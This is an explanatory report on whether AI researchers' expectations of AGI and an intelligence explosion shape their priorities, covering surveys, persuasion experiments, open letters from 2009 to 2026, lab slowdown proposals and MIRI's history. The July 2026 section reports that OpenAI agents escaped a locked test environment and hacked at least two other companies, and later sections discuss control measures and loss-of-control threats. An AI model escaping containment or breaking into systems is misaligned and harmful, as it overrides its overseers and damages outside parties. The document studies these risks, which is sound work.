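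Answers to other survey statements are also hard to interpret. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a value judgement. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but wants to prepare now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" also commits a respondent to little. At least 20 percent of Field's respondents agreed with this and also thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks.

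Self-selection can bias estimates of how researchers' beliefs are related, as well as the percentages who hold each belief. If mainly worried people answer, nearly everyone in the sample has similar priorities, and beliefs about timing will seem to affect priorities less than they do. If worried and annoyed people answer but indifferent people don't, the sample will have too few people in the middle, and the two groups will look further apart than they are. Without information about the people who didn't respond, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

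The available evidence suggests that researchers' expected dates for AGI are at best weak predictors of what they say deserves attention. Their answers also reveal little about what they work on, since a researcher can agree that catastrophic risks matter and still spend the whole week making models faster. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide a stronger test because it surveys its experts repeatedly. If it also asked about their current work, it could show whether the experts whose forecasts changed most after METR's report were more likely to change projects.

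## Experiments that tried to change beliefs or priorities

Even if a panel tracked experts before and after METR's report, it would be hard to tell what caused any change in their work. Those who shortened their timelines might have already wanted to switch projects, or their employers might have changed direction. An experiment can address this problem by randomly choosing who reads some new evidence about AGI, so that readers and non-readers have, on average, the same employers, training and temperament. If the readers then expect AGI sooner and choose different work, the new belief is probably the cause.

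Showing people evidence about AI can test how beliefs affect their choice of work only if the evidence changes those beliefs and affects the choice only through them. A report on how well AI writes code might lead a researcher to expect AGI sooner, but it might also directly convince the researcher that coding agents are a good topic. Most experiments measured concern about AI rather than choice of work, and most participants were members of the public.

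### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

The largest experiments tested the objection that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The participants were members of the public, not AI researchers or funders.

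One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

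The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
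| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about what AI could do to humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that supports the distraction objection came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The larger June experiment, with 4,800 participants rather than 3,000, did not reproduce this. Its reported figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. People in the June experiment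 considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one danger only by spending less on others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accordingly treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

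### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing the effect of timelines than Hoes and Gilardi, who varied what people read about danger but not about dates. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Participants' support for retraining workers or providing a universal basic income hardly changed.

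Accounts of the study differ on how the forecasts affected worry about jobs. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job losses in the next decade than the 2026 forecast did, and that Menon and Zhang suspect many people didn't believe the earlier date. If so, the experiment barely changed beliefs about timing, which makes it a weak test of whether those beliefs affect priorities. AI researchers may find an early date easier to believe than the public does, but they also have more reasons to reject it.

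An hour of in-person argument can have a larger effect, at least on newcomers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens to cause human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

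The study had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and people who have just heard a talk may feel they ought to agree with it. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 percent already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the event could hardly increase that share. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts fits Field's small experiment, in which short readings had no significant effect on AI experts. People who already know the arguments have less reason to change their minds on hearing them again.

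Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on about a thousand members of the public and found that messages about existential risk mobilised them least. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worked better. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs campaigns about AI, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work.

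### Months of argument between informed people

Short readings might fail because people need more time to consider a difficult argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people several months, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various global dangers. They wrote forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

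By the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One participant often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning it was about. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

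Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, because nobody could soon prove a forecast for 2100 wrong. As evidence, they note that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

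Participants may also have had little evidence that should have changed their minds about the long run. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on these questions overall, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The experts did better on AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters had more reason to shorten their timelines afterwards.

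The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, and published the results in 2024. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

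Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these median forecasts:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
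| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap in the main forecast narrowed by about five percentage points, but the debates may not have caused this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved without the debates.

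The groups still differed over how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The remaining gap isn't explained by misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, or by disagreement about whether powerful AI is possible this century. The groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

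One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR would report AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Peers might persuade one another or all respond to the same new evidence.

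Real events also change such beliefs slowly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same people in 2025, and again nine months later, to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale of technological importance where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. A level is a large step, so a forecast could change meaningfully and still stay within one. The AI Futures Project changed its views faster in November 2026, but its members study timelines professionally, and METR had given them unusually direct evidence.

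The tournament gives a hint that priorities might stay the same even if beliefs did move. Experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the later collaboration, one sceptic argued that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. These answers fit the threshold models, in which large differences in belief sometimes leave the best choice unchanged. But the $10,000 was hypothetical, and the organisers did not randomly change anyone's beliefs to see whether their allocations changed too.

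### An experiment on researchers and funders

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given AI researchers or funders new information about timelines and then measured what they chose to work on or fund. Such an experiment is feasible, since *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included AI researchers in a survey experiment on a different subject. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Their support for the project differed clearly depending on the safeguards described in the question.

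A similar experiment could ask some researchers to suppose that AGI will arrive in 2029 and others to suppose 2045, and then ask which projects they would choose. It would be inexpensive and would not require persuading anyone, but it would show only what researchers think they would do.

A more decisive experiment would change real beliefs shortly before real decisions. Suitable participants would include new PhD students choosing a topic, applicants for research fellowships and people reviewing grant proposals. It could run as follows:

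1. Participants give their probability that AGI, under a fixed definition, will arrive within five, ten and twenty years. They also state how likely they think an intelligence explosion is and how dangerous it would be, and describe the projects they are considering and how long each would take.
2. The experimenters randomly assign accurate material of equal length. One group reads evidence for short timelines, such as METR's report on Anthropic. Another reads evidence for longer ones, such as Tadepalli's reply. A control group reads about an unrelated technical subject.
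3. Participants state their beliefs again, immediately and a month later.
4. They divide a research budget among proposals, and the experimenters pay out some of the allocations, chosen at random. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, offers a ready-made list of safety topics. The list would also need projects that make AI more capable, and both quick and slow projects of each kind.
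5. A year later, the experimenters check what participants actually did, using their papers, grant applications and jobs.

More persuasive material would greatly reduce the number of people the experiment needs. Suppose half of the control group would choose a quick project. If the material shortens the timelines of one person in ten, and half of those people switch from a slow project to a quick one, the share choosing a quick project rises only to 55 percent. An experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With three groups, that is more people than answered the largest AI Impacts survey. If the material shortened the timelines of four people in ten, the share would rise to 70 percent, and about 90 people per group would be enough. A day spent with unpublished evidence and the people who collected it might therefore be a better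 treatment than a five-minute article.

If one member of a laboratory reads METR's report and tells colleagues in the control group about it, they receive part of the treatment and the measured effect shrinks. Assigning whole laboratories to the same material would reduce this problem but would require more participants. There are too few major funders for a large trial, but a foundation could randomly vary the briefing it gives outside reviewers before they score proposals.

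Even a clear result could have more than one explanation. If researchers came to expect AGI sooner but kept their projects, their stated beliefs might only be justifications for their work, or the same project might still be the best choice under both forecasts. The descriptions collected at the start would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher whose only options take six years has little to switch to. It would be harder to explain why someone who expects AGI within two years passed up a promising six-month project.

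## What expert panels and open letters asked for, 2009 to 2026

Without an experiment of this kind, another way to compare beliefs with priorities is to look at what researchers with different expectations of a singularity jointly asked for in panels and open letters. In 2009 and 2015, these groups asked for research. By 2026, many of the people building frontier AI were asking for ways to control how fast it develops.

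### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel of 25 researchers, including himself, to study AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the members, including Margaret Boden, who rejects long-range forecasts, and Andrew Ng, who later compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

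Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel nevertheless generally supported further work on ways to understand complex computer systems and verify how they might behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and work out how likely its different versions were. These members suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

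Horvitz and Selman gave no probability for an intelligence explosion and no detailed argument against one. They came closest when they observed that AI had progressed gradually, at a pace AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing. The panel did not object to preparing for dangers that had not yet appeared. It recommended early work on malicious software that could learn about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such attack. Its members seem to have treated the two dangers differently because they found this kind of software more plausible than an intelligence explosion.

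Some panelists thought that a sense of urgency among non-experts formed the background to the study, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. If they were right, belief in a singularity helped put control on the agenda of researchers who rejected that belief. The two sides also shared at least one priority, which was collaboration between people and machines. The panel wanted more investment in it. When a 2012 book reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, a commentator who took the singularity seriously said the most important measure for a good outcome was better software and hardware for such collaboration.

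In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that "a good fraction" of AI researchers changed their opinion about five years after the panel. He said the main reason was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear, which let engineers use planning and reasoning techniques that had previously lacked real input. Neural networks had also improved dramatically with more data and computing power, which many researchers had not expected. By this account, technical progress changed researchers' minds more than arguments about a singularity did.

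Selman's proposals changed much less. He saw no consensus on what to do, and thought AI would be harder to contain than the experiments of 1975 because autonomous weapons and self-driving cars use much the same technology. He recommended provable limits on a system's behaviour, or separate AI modules to monitor it while it runs. Provable limits are close to what the panel had requested when most of its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

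### The 2015 letter

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new long-running study back to the 2009 panel. A larger effort came in 2015, when attendees of a conference on the future of AI helped draft a list of research priorities. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the list, and research grants followed. Signers included Nick Bostrom, who had just published a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, who has long dismissed such dangers.

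Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the list and described it as a natural continuation of work such as the panel's. It begins with jobs, law and ethics, then divides the technical work on making AI dependable into four problems:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly. Ideally they can prove that it meets its specification.
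- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- Security is about stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running, for example by taking over from a self-driving car.

Researchers can work on any of these problems without believing in AGI. The long-term part of the list covers the same themes for systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification, for instance, becomes harder when a system repeatedly improves itself. Ideally, each version would prove that the next one is safe before handing over to it. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine can't use the obvious method to certify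 a successor that reasons with an equally powerful system.

Russell and colleagues argued that this long-term research was worth a modest investment if the chance of such AI in the foreseeable future was more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

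People who disagreed widely about the chance of highly capable AI could all accept the argument for modest research, even if only some of them would have supported a halt to development. Such research had small drawbacks, like the precautions that Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept.

### From research to restraint

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signers, including Elon Musk, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

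In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The sentence contains no date, no mention of an intelligence explosion and no request for any particular research or law, so people who feared runaway self-improvement could sign it alongside people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus.

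Many critics objected that the statement drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign that the public was distracted in this way. Others asked why company heads were building a technology they said could cause extinction, and suspected them of trying to advertise its power or shape regulation. This suspicion fits the executives better than it fits Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had just left Google. A third objection was that calling something a "priority" commits nobody to do anything. That is fair, but the vagueness also helped people with incompatible plans agree in public that the danger was serious. LeCun, who had supported the research agenda of 2015, still rejected the warning of 2023.

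In October 2025 a Future of Life Institute letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. This went further than the 2015 request for safety research alongside development, because development would now have to wait for that research to succeed. By the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the letter, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and figures from the political left and right. By contrast, most researchers in AAAI's survey earlier that year opposed halting AGI research on similar terms. Anyone could sign the letter, and its signature count doesn't measure how many people disagreed.

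### The July 2026 letter from inside the labs

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two events that preceded the next major letter. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

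A week later, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter describes an intelligence explosion without using the term. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signers by the following day.

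The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this one of the letter's main strengths, because people could sign even if they thought a slowdown premature. This revives some of the reasoning from 2015. People who would disagree about when to slow down can still agree to build the means to do it, because building them requires much less sacrifice than using them.

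Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk Kestin and Soares studied, thought the wording was too soft. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it at once instead of describing how it could improve people's commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. The ambiguity probably attracted more signers but made it harder to tell what they believed.

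Mowshowitz also quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google employees. Anthropic staff may be more worried about AI risk, since the company attracts people who care about it. They also had less to fear from signing, because their chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it too, but a much smaller share of its staff signed, so company approval can't fully explain the difference.

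### The September 2026 warning

Company leaders went further on 12 September. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had warned that day that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists the paper as its own, although it comes from a programme at the University of Cambridge.

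The paper relies on recent measurements as well as theory. By Anthropic's figures, AI carried out 26 percent of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less. It also gives reasons this might not happen, which Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, summarises as limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Thorstad and others had raised largely the same doubts. The paper treats them as reasons for uncertainty, but argues that governments must prepare anyway because there may be no time to act once an intelligence explosion starts.

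They want governments to do three things. The first is to find out how far automation has gone, through auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on the pace of progress. The second is to prepare ways to limit an intelligence explosion, such as a cap on how fast capabilities can grow, isolated computer networks for automated research and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. The third is to prepare society for the effects, for instance with emergency plans for cyberattacks and loss of control.

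In 2009 the panel wanted methods to verify how computer systems behave. The 2026 paper calls for tools to verify that countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. The new demand adds to the old one. Researchers who expect decades of gradual progress can ask for funding to solve a technical problem, but those who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years may first need to ask for a slowdown so that there is time to do the work.

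Horvitz had a part in both documents and may have changed his mind between them, but the 2009 report describes the panel's overall opinion, not his own. The two positions are also less opposed than they look. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but wanted some research on its likelihood, while the 2026 paper describes one as possible and urgent but far from certain.

### Amodei's proposals and "regulatory capture"

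On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the labs, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that his plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

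The waiting period would have a larger effect the faster AI could improve itself. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to develop each generation of models. A 75-day wait would reduce its output from about three generations a year to just under two. If AI cut development time to 30 days, the same wait would reduce it from about twelve to three and a half. Even if development were instant, the lab could produce no more than five generations a year. But the wait would not limit how much more capable each generation was, so a lab could respond by making fewer but larger improvements.

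David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, so the rules would also cover developers using a hundredth as much computing power. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 20 percent of the income of a company earning $100 million, but 0.2 percent for one earning $10 billion.

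This is a serious objection to a low cutoff, but legislators could answer it by raising the cutoff. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would mainly restrict companies, including Anthropic, that already use their best models to build better ones. Anthropic could still benefit from a limit on every company's speed if that stopped rivals from overtaking it, so we can't tell from the proposal's effects alone whether Amodei is acting from fear or self-interest.

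In September Sacks had suggested a different test of sincerity. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted liability for harmful products, rather than official approval, to discipline AI companies. But a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer, because its competitors carry on. The July signers gave this reason for seeking coordination. One would therefore expect both frightened and cynical companies to refuse to stop alone.

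Sacks's preference for liability also fits his beliefs about the danger. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic". Courts can make a company pay after an ordinary accident, but they would be little help after an irreversible loss of control, the outcome many advocates of a slowdown fear.

People who distrust AI companies can still support limits on AI development while rejecting the version those companies propose. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticised Trump for claiming that no regulation was necessary, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

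### What signatures can show about belief

Commenters on the July letter interpreted its request differently. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signers and 70 comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted to slow it down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one made in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic interpreted slowing down as moving more effort into safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development.

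These signers are all willing to prepare, but they don't share a forecast, and a count of signatures would not show their differences. Only about 6 percent of signers left a comment, so the range of opinion among the rest may be wider or narrower. Some signers were reacting to recent events. Walker Smith of Meta cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which would be alarming whether or not AI ever improves itself explosively.

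About a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected trouble at work or in public. Signing publicly is better evidence of conviction when it could bring such trouble. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was adding to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

People who sincerely sign a letter may still do the same work every day. Nicholas Joseph, who signed, leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude. He wrote that AI was doing more of the team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, yet his job is to make the next model better. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who also signed, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

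Companies have made a few sacrifices. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for a law or for its rivals, and Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents' escape. The pause is the greater sacrifice and so the stronger sign of concern, but it followed a security failure that had already harmed other companies. OpenAI might have paused for that reason even if nobody there expected an intelligence explosion.

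## Organisations founded by people who expected a singularity

Several people who expected a singularity have founded research organisations since 2000, some after writing down their expectations. The organisations' policies have ranged from building superhuman AI as fast as possible to campaigning for a worldwide halt to its development. Founding an organisation takes years of work, so it is better evidence of people's priorities than signing a letter.

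### The Singularity Institute, from hastening AI to stopping it

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed human ability. Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010, but preferred 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and wanted AI to arrive first. He also wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and considered moving the project to Australia or China.

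Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Bourgon, the institute's present chief executive, explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI quickly because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, a superintelligence would choose good goals by itself, so the control problem would need little work.

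The founders gave up this assumption in stages. By June 2001 Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for AI with benevolent goals. The institute still meant to build such an AI soon, and in July it began developing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 he re-examined his proposals from 1997, realised how dangerous they would have been if they had worked, and decided he was not ready to write code. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

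Yudkowsky still expected a singularity, but no longer expected it to go well by default. The institute dropped Flare even though, by his account, AGI researchers lost respect for anyone who admitted to not being ready to code. This is fairly good evidence that a belief about control changed its research programme. However, he wrote the account six years later, and the institute may have had other reasons to drop Flare, such as technical difficulties.

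From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built communities interested in rationality and catastrophic risk, and ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. It sold the summit in December 2012, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematics. One problem it studied was how a machine that modifies itself could trust its successor's reasoning. This problem is related to Gödel's theorem and also appeared in the research priorities of 2015. MIRI (2013) gave mostly practical reasons for the change. Universities with more prestige than MIRI had begun to publicise AI risk, good strategic research was hard to buy, and mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they thought it socially important. None of these reasons involved a new forecast of when AGI would arrive.

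MIRI's leaders agreed on the danger and on the next few years' work, but not on whether the mathematics was meant to help the institute eventually build AI itself. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, describes a compromise with Yudkowsky over the bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a superhuman AI with humane goals. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never need to build one, while Yudkowsky was more confident that it should try.

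In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by today's standard methods, and it kept much of this work secret. Three years later Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". One reason he gave was that it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. This is a rare written example of the threshold reasoning described earlier, in which a slow project loses its value because the deadline is too close. Soares also cited his uncertainty about whether the theory was sound and whether MIRI had carried out the work well.

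After two years of looking for alternatives, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023. Bourgon gives two main reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which made it look even less likely that a technical solution would be found in time. The public and politicians also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. In a poll that autumn, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

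Short timelines alone would not have led to this policy, because MIRI's staff had expected AGI fairly soon for years but had thought an international halt even less likely than a technical solution. Stewart (2024), in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, reports that MIRI had become both more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. One member of staff publicly disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and should concentrate on technical work to support regulation. Yudkowsky had proposed evading AI regulation in his plan of January 2000, before he founded the institute, but by December 2025 MIRI was helping to design regulation by working out detailed ways to halt the development of superintelligence (MIRI, 2025).

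### Goertzel, Wang and the dispute over proof

Another group of researchers set out to build AGI while most of the field worked on narrower problems. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang helped start a series of AGI conferences in the 2000s, including the one where Baum and colleagues ran their 2009 survey. Although both wanted to build AGI, Goertzel hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" and thought a sudden takeoff was possible, while Wang expected neither.

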